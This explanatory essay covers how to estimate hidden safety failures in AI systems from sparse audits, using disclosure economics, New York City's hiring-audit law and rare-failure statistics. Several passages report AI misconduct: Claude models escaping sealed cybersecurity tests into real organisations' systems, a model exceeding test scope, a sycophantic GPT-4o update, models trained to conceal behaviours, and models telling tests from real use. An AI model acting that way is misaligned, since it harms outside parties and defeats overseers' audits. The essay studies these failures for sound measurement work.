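# Estimating hidden safety failures in unaudited AI systems from the audited ones

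## What is being estimated when most AI systems have not been audited?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of a dataset behind one, for specified failures. Some developers audit their own products, and government institutes, research groups and other outsiders audit a few more, but audits are sparse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, which are products that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, and found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, and that outside scrutiny of AI is less rigorous than that of consumer goods, company accounts or food supply chains.

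Anyone who wants to know how often AI systems fail therefore has to infer it from the existing audits. This means estimating both the failures that audits missed and the failures in systems that were never audited. Both estimates depend a good deal on exactly what one counts.

### Basic terms

A *system* is a product as people use it, meaning a model plus the software, tools and safeguards around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a system, and the Claude model inside it is a component. Nearly all of the agents in the index run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so counting models would give a very different total from counting products. The unit also matters for judging safety. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one component.

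Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use *audit* broadly to mean the evaluation of performance against expected behaviour. They sort audits by who performs them: the company itself (first-party), a contractual partner such as a customer (second-party) or an ostensibly independent body (third-party). Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for third parties with deep access to non-public information. The broad sense is more useful for estimation, because a developer's internal search and an outsider's probe both produce findings that someone may later generalise from. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic,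 2026) disclosed three incidents, each involving unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

A *failure* is a defect or behaviour that breaches a stated safety standard, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published standard for its models, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, so this behaviour was a failure from the update's release, days before the company withdrew it. A failure is *hidden* as long as it exists but appears in no published finding.

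*Prevalence* is the share of systems, data items or uses that have a given failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of the hacking skills of the model Claude Mythos 5, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test, with effects on real people and organisations. The prevalence of this failure across the 43 runs was 21%.

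*Sensitivity* is the probability that an audit reports a failure that is present, where "reports" means includes in the audit's results, whether or not those results are made public. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have a concerning behaviour and not to admit to it, then had an automated investigator examine them. With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, which is its sensitivity on these models.

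A *false positive* is a reported failure that turns out not to be one. After its July search, Anthropic ran a far wider one over 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that closer review of the flagged transcripts found no new case as serious as those the company already knew about. If each flag were treated as a report of a serious intrusion, nearly all of the 9.2 million would be false positives.

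### Four ways a failure stays hidden

An audited system may have failures in parts that nobody tested. OpenAI's sycophantic update went through several layers of review before launch. The standard evaluations of behaviour looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. But no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. A similar gap lasted for years in face recognition. Raji and colleagues recount that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of such software before 2019, and so overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

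Repeating the same tests more carefully would not have exposed either problem. Correcting for the tests' sensitivity does not help either if that sensitivity was measured only on failures the tests were built to catch. Capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap of several incomplete lists, helps if another search covered the neglected part. If no search did, researchers can only calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data and stated assumptions allow.

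Audits also miss failures that are within their scope. Each of the 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was looking for it. The investigator could submit ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success, but its success rate was only 58.0% even with the best set of tools. Sensitivity also varies from one failure to another. When the investigator could consult transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing tool, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Yet it recognised undue deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, while its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Correcting for sensitivity addresses these missed failures. So does capture-recapture, which can estimate how many failures several searches all missed, even if no search's sensitivity has been measured in a laboratory.

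Whether a failure counts as "not tested" or "tested and missed" can depend on how the audit's scope is defined. In August 2026, while assembling records to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts from runs with internet access that its July search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. That failure was not tested if the audit is defined as a scan of the 141,000 transcripts, but it was tested and missed if the audit is defined as a review of all the company's cybersecurity tests. Estimated sensitivity is higher under the narrower definition, so anyone who quotes an estimate needs to say which definition it uses.

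Someone may also find a failure and not publish it. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Access terms can also limit what outside reviewers publish. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026 under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. For a second review, Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Readers then know that something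 was withheld, though not what it was, which is more than they learn when a whole review goes unpublished. Better testing does not solve this problem. It requires studying selection effects, meaning differences between audited and unaudited systems that come from how audits are assigned, volunteered or published, and, where the amount withheld is unknown, putting bounds on the estimate.

Finally, the failure may lie in a system that nobody audited. The number of such systems is uncertain. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents and kept 30, while another list they cite has more than 600 "agentic" systems and products. Even for the 30, they found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields. They marked these fields "None found" and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. Any estimate of hidden failures has to preserve this distinction, because missing information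 could mean a clean audit, a damning one or no audit.

Anthropic's own incidents were in this position until July 2026. PBS reported that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked another company. Anthropic then urged other laboratories to run similar reviews. Three methods provide information about unaudited systems. Random audits, which select systems by chance with known probabilities, give direct evidence about those left unaudited. Bounds show how much can be known without random selection. Studying dependence, the tendency of two systems to share failures more or less often than chance would produce, shows when a finding in one system is evidence about another.

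### The share, the number and the worst

"How bad the problem is" can mean the share of systems that fail, the number of failures, or the severity of the worst failure.

Turning a count of failures into a share requires a denominator, which public records of AI failures seldom supply. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), an article for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. Whether that is a high rate depends on how many runs the incidents came from. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in incident databases, which favour highly visible events, and suggests that audit data from the organisations deploying the systems would be the most direct source of denominators. The count also covers only failures that were found, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026)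 points out that more discoveries in one group of systems can simply reflect that those systems are easier to test.

Converting a share into a number requires the size of the population. A prevalence of 10% means 3 failing agents if the population is the 30 in the index, and 60 if it is a list of 600. The conversion also requires defining what counts as one failure. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) gives the July result as three incidents, spanning six runs, out of 141,006 runs. That result can be reported as three failures, as six, or as a prevalence of about one run in 23,500.

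That last figure and the 9 runs in 43 from the UK tests both concern Claude models in cybersecurity exercises, yet they differ by a factor of several thousand. Much of the gap has to do with what the testers did and what they counted. The UK institute had deliberately switched internet access on, and its tally of nine covers unsanctioned actions in general, whereas the July search looked for intrusions into outside systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point that a measured harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat under study and the sampling. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

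The worst failure is harder still to reach from the other two quantities, especially when it is rare. Kaur works this out for a test that finds nothing wrong. Take two hypotheses: a model produces harmful output at rate *p*, or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts all pass, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by the factor

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, and *p* = 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so a clean result is strong evidence and cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold. With *p* = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. With *p* at one in 100,000, Λ is 0.997, and the clean result is almost no evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if *p* is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A long run of good results on common failures is therefore compatible with almost any belief about a rare, catastrophic failure.

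Averages can mislead about the worst case even when failures are common. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) examines statistical models that stand in for laboratory experiments when engineers choose among designs. This is a different sort of audit, but the same arithmetic applies. Two models had nearly equal error rates on randomly drawn candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%, but in deployment one failed 0% of the time and the other 100%. The errors of the model that always failed were among the candidates the selection process searched, and random sampling does not test for that.

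Knowing the worst failure also does not tell us how many failures there are. Anthropic's wide scan found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", but that does not show how many milder ones the transcripts contain. A count of four incidents also gives each the same weight, although SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Claude Mythos 5's recklessness concerned the company most.

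### An example with 200 systems

Suppose a market contains 200 AI systems, all subject to the same safety standard. Auditors have examined 40 and publicly reported that 10 of those fail. How many of the 200 fail?

The naive estimate applies the failure rate among audited systems to all 200 systems. Ten of the 40 audited systems failed, or 25%, which gives 50 failing systems in total. Ten of these are already known, so an estimated 40 more are among the 160 unaudited systems. The estimate counts each failing system once, even if it has six separate defects or could cause a disaster.

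The calculation makes three main assumptions. One is perfect detection: the auditors tested every part of the 40 systems to which the standard applies, caught every failure there and reported no false positives. Another is full publication, so that the 30 systems without a published failure are systems in which nobody found one. (It also takes the findings to be current, although Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.)

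The remaining assumption is that the audited systems resemble the rest. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the institute's statistical guidance, distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The two can differ, and they require different calculations. Similarly, 25% is the failure rate among the 40 audited systems, and applying it to the other 160 is an inference. If the 40 were chosen at random, the inference would be sound apart from sampling error. If the developers volunteered, or a regulator chose systems it suspected, the other 160 could have a quite different failure rate, and the 40 audit results alone could not reveal it.

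## Which systems get audited, and whose failures become public?

Auditors seldom choose systems at random. They examine a system because its developer released it openly or invited them in, because it is well known, because somebody complained, or because a law requires an audit. These reasons lead to audits of different kinds of systems, and they also affect how hard auditors look and whether anyone publishes the results.

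### Routes into an audit

Anyone can test a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download. They don't need the developer's permission and can run as many tests as they can afford. If an open system and a closed one have the same failures, the open one will tend to collect more published findings and so look worse. But researchers who can run a model may still not know how its developer built it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

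Before large language models, academic auditors depended on a weaker kind of openness, the public website. They queried systems directly, wrote programs that posed as users or recruited real users to run tests. For *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 audits, of which 25 examined search engines, 12 advertising systems and 8 recommendation systems. At least 8 of the 21 discrimination audits involved Google or its subsidiary Jigsaw. Bandy found little on Twitter, TikTok or LinkedIn, although their algorithms were widely influential. Bandy excluded studies of systems that do not face the public, so the review could not show how often those were examined.

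Google's place in that literature is due in large part to its fame, which can bias the results in either direction. More people look for failures in a famous product and so find more, but its developer also hears about those failures and can fix them. A 2018 audit in Bandy's review tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Face++ had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. A follow-up study checked whether companies had narrowed such gaps and also found disparities in other commercial systems. A company that fixes its product after an audit may end up with both a better system than its unaudited competitors and a longer record of published failures.

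When complaints trigger audits, the audited systems should look worse than the rest, because a complaint is some evidence of failure. These audits also favour failures that victims can see. A user knows when a chatbot gives alarming advice, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how software scored the other candidates.

When the developer invites the auditor, the effect is usually the opposite. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, while researchers who probe without permission risk losing access or receiving legal threats. A developer can offer its best system and choose a sympathetic examiner, and an examiner who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. But invited auditors may see far more than outsiders do, and preparing for them can reveal failures, as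 it did with Anthropic's fourth cybersecurity incident. Invitation therefore probably skews the selection toward better systems, but it can expose more failures in each system selected.

Access also determines which kinds of failure auditors can look for. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. An institute that doesn't run models itself depends on others to repeat its tests when a new model comes out.

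A legal duty to audit would remove selection if it covered every system, left nobody any discretion and were effectively enforced. Laws generally fall short of that, so whoever decides which systems the law covers selects which ones get audited. New York City's law on hiring software, discussed below, leaves this decision largely to employers.

### How much outsiders can see

The AI Agent Index shows how little safety evidence is published, even for famous products. To qualify, an agent had to attract at least 10,000 searches (or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), come from a company worth at least $1 billion, or come from a developer with a recognised place in the industry, such as membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Staufer and colleagues found that developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about third-party testing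 for 23 agents and documented it for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Of the 13 highly autonomous agents, four had published safety evaluations of their own: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from three large developers.

Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller products may show different patterns, so obscure agents do not necessarily disclose even less than prominent ones. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry and received substantive comments on 4 of the 30. The response was better for the 2024 edition, which had broader criteria and included agents built by academic groups, many of which replied.

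The number of known problems is also a poor guide to which agents are safer. Staufer and colleagues list eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. One is Claude Code, the only agent for which they found information in all eight safety fields. Kimi OK Computer, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is not on the list, but they found information in only one of its eight fields. Ranking agents by known problems would put Kimi ahead of Claude Code, though the more obvious difference between them is how much anyone knows about each.

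In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied evaluations of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost and the working conditions of data labourers and moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored the reporting on each topic from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context). Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap remained on all seven topics in a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as provider, country and year, with the odds of a higher score roughly 9 to 100 times lower for developers.

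Much of that gap comes from how the sources were collected. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations on each topic, so a paper without an evaluation of bias was unlikely to turn up in the search for bias. They included developers' reports whether or not the reports covered the topic, and many scored zero. A statistical model cannot remove this difference, because the third-party papers that would have scored zero are missing from the data. The figures show that developers often publish nothing on these subjects, but a developer may run tests that it never publishes, so we can't conclude that a typical outside evaluation is three times as thorough as a typical internal one. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is rather than how well the system performed, so a 3 could describe an excellent system or a terrible one.

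Third parties also evaluated popular models more. Models from the United States received the most evaluations, followed by Chinese models, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to how widely people use them. They acknowledge that their own search also favoured prominent models, but still conclude that evaluators have neglected whole categories of less prominent ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index more directly measures what companies are willing to publish. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour because the 2025 edition added questions and set stricter criteria for several others, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs disclosed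 its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues' index has a selection problem of its own, since they contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They found that companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were more transparent than those that sell to consumers. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that business agents had the most gaps, with no public information in 66% of safety fields, against 44% for chat products. Both findings can be true because the two indexes measure different things. Wan and colleagues scored companies on their main models, across a hundred questions that range from water use to terms of service, whereas Staufer and colleagues looked for safety information about particular products. A company can therefore score well on the first index and still publish little about the safety of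 a particular product.

### When silence is bad news

There is a well-known economic argument for treating the many fields that developers leave empty as evidence of problems. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who stays silent reveals that its product is bad.

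Suppose every developer knows its system's safety score, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Publishing the score costs nothing and customers can verify it, so a developer can either publish the true score or stay silent. Customers cannot see an unpublished score, so they value the system as if it had the average unpublished score.

Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume that a system with no published score is as safe as the average unpublished system. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every developer with a score above 50 does better by publishing. Once they have all published, the remaining scores lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. Developers with scores above 25 then do better by publishing too, which lowers the average to 12.5, and the process continues toward zero.

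Let *s* be the value customers place on a system with no published score. Any developer whose score *q* is greater than *s* gains by publishing, so every developer who doesn't publish has *q* ≤ *s*. But *s* is also the average score of the developers who don't publish, and if none of them scores above that average, they must all have the same score. When scores are spread evenly, developers keep publishing until only those with the lowest score are left, so customers can safely assume that a system with no published score has the lowest one.

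The conclusion weakens quickly when publishing is costly. Boyan Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, analysed this case. In the example, suppose that publishing costs the equivalent of *c* points, including the price of the test. Developers above some threshold *t* publish, and the silent ones average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

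*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If publishing has a cost of 10 points, only scores below 20 go unpublished. At a cost of 30, all scores below 60 do, including many that are better than average. Above 50 points, nobody publishes, so a missing score carries no information.

Optional testing has a similar effect, because a developer that never ran a test has nothing to publish. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined firms that may or may not have information and cannot prove that they lack it. Suppose that half the developers in the example have tested their systems, that whether they did so has nothing to do with quality, and that publishing is free again. Untested systems average 50. Tested systems below the threshold *t* hide among them, and the threshold settles where it equals the average of the whole silent group:

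*t* = [½ × 50 + ½ × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [½ + ½ × (*t*/100)]

This gives a publication threshold of about 41. Not publishing is still weak evidence that a system is less safe than average. Systems without published results average 41 instead of 50, but about seven in ten of their developers have never tested them. Published results average about 71, although all tested systems average 50, so anyone who generalised from the published audits would think the market much safer than it is.

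The Transparency Index's results suggest that companies' silence about AI has mixed causes. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers used information that companies had already made public, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score to 58. Some of this information was harmless, such as several companies' explanation that they used no human labour to create training data. If Grossman and Milgrom's argument had applied in full, companies with such answers would have published them without being asked.

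Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of model developers, who gave reasons for gaps in reporting, some more innocent than others. Some cited a shortage of staff or good tests. One said that companies often run an evaluation only when it helps sell the product, bears on business results or is required by regulators. Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Any of these reasons could explain an empty field.

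The legal risk of publishing an audit depends on the result. An unfavorable result may give a plaintiff evidence, and even a favorable one raises questions about how the auditor reached it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing either.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make voluntary disclosure mandatory. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law sets no minimum ratio,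 but under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how well the duty worked. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to catch anything the students had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

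The true rate among New York employers may well be lower. The researchers drew their sample from a list of 511 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the top providers of internships. The list also included employers from a pilot search that had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 stayed on the list, the sample would include about 11 of them on average, which is most of the 18.

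Yet the other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool. It may use one without having heard of the law, or have concluded that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have kept its audit private. It may have notified applicants by email or post, or published the documents on a page of its website that the students did not find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

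The main difficulty is that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different obligations, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers or can calculate what share of them comply.

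The employers that did publish audits reported reassuring results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study had the impression that many, if not most, tools on the market would violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers suppress bad results, but their data are what one would expect if they did.

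An employer with a bad audit may reasonably decide to risk a fine for ignoring the law rather than a discrimination case. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

Still, the gap between nine ratios in 386 and "many, if not most" tools is smaller than it looks, because an audit report contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for a tool to fall short of the four-fifths rule. The 386 ratios come from 13 distinct reports. If all nine low ratios were in one report, 8% of the reports would show a problem, and if they were in nine different reports, 69% would. The published figure of about 2% is a share of ratios, so it is a poor guide to the share of tools that fall short.

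The city's own enforcement did not fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One likely reason is that 75% of the test complaints the state's auditors called in to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore very poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

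The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies had posted the results. The number of companies involved may be smaller, since one company can have several potential violations, and the violations remain unconfirmed. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all of the Comptroller's findings in full.

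The department's choice of the 32 companies matters at least as much as what it missed when reviewing them. Timko and Schmidt note that the department took all 32 from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published bias audits. The review therefore covered employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had published no audit. Even a flawless review could not have shown how many other employers used unaudited tools.

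The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could investigate proactively but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power. The department accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. If the department uses these resources to investigate hiring software, recorded violations could rise steeply even while employers' compliance improves.

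## How much does an audit miss in the system it examines?

In the example of 200 systems, we assumed that auditors catch every failure in the 40 systems they examine. In practice they miss some, either because the failure never occurs during the tests or because nobody recognises it when it does. Basic probability can put a limit on the failures that never occur during the tests. Unrecognised failures are harder to estimate, because someone first has to measure the audit's sensitivity.

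### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and an auditor tests it on *n* uses drawn at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would be very surprising. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper limit, and it solves

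(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, after 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If people then use the system 10 million times, the clean result is still compatible with 10,000 failures. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that an auditor needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of uses, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

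The true rate may well be zero, so the upper limit is not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that the auditor drew the tests at random from the uses that matter and would recognise any failure that occurred. If the auditor recognises only half of the failures, each test finds one with probability *p*/2, and the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The larger difficulty is that bringing the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

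### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test by recording how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested for. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the query many times or, for one specific output, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Two queries that both passed the test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a thousand.

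Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow fairly regularly with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in *n*. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme value theory allows, the score of *Q*(*n*) rises linearly with log *n*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

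Each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks −log *Q*(*n*) by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. Then −log *Q*(*n*) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At that rate, it will be 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in 60, compared with about one in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

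To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake in safety work, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

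The same approach covers risk that builds up over many queries. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

If a million independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.9%. A developer could therefore find no query that reliably breaks the model and still be almost certain to see a failure after release.

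The method has been most useful where researchers could check its answer, in deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Extending the line to billions of queries requires assuming that it stays straight. With only ten data points, an unlucky set of test queries can also tilt the line. A bigger problem is that Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. They did not study what happens when people use a model differently from how its developer tested it, although they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

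### When real use differs from the test

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer tests it mostly in dry weather and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose the car drives well on dry roads but fails whenever it snows, and it snows on one test drive in 10,000. The chance that 3,000 random test drives include no snow is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. In that case the results look the same as a safe car's, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. For an owner who drives in snow on half of all trips, the true failure rate is 50%.

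Srivastava turns this into a theorem. Let ε be the share of tests that contain the trigger (here, snow), δ its share in real use, and *L* the amount by which the trigger worsens the system's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator runs *m* random tests and estimates the risk in deployment by any method at all. For either the safe system or the unsafe one, the expected error is at least

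(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

For the car, with δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1, this is about 0.09, so the estimate will be off by at least nine percentage points on average. A better statistical method cannot reduce this minimum error, because the two cars produce the same data three times out of four.

An auditor who thinks of snow can test in snow, then weight the results by how often each owner will meet it. The upper limit on the failure rate in each condition then depends on the number of tests in that condition. If 30 of the 3,000 clean tests took place in snow, the upper limit for snow is about 10% rather than 0.1%. The theorem matters when nobody has thought of the trigger, or when it is hard to reproduce. Srivastava proves a related limit for auditors who choose each test based on earlier results. In the worst case, where the triggers are scattered so irregularly that every test is equally likely to hit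 one, choosing tests this way does not help. Auditing is even harder when a model can distinguish tests from real use, because real use is then the trigger. In that case ε is close to zero and δ is close to one, and more tests of the same kind add almost no information.

### Correcting for failures that auditors did not recognise

Suppose now that the failure does lie within the tests and the question is whether the auditor recognises it. Besides sensitivity, this calculation needs *specificity*, the probability that an audit clears a system that does not have the failure. If the true prevalence is *p*, the share of systems that auditors report as failing is

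*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the failing systems that auditors catch, and the other term counts the sound systems that they wrongly report. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Srivastava derives the same formula to correct the results of probes, which are classifiers that look for triggers in a model's internal activity.

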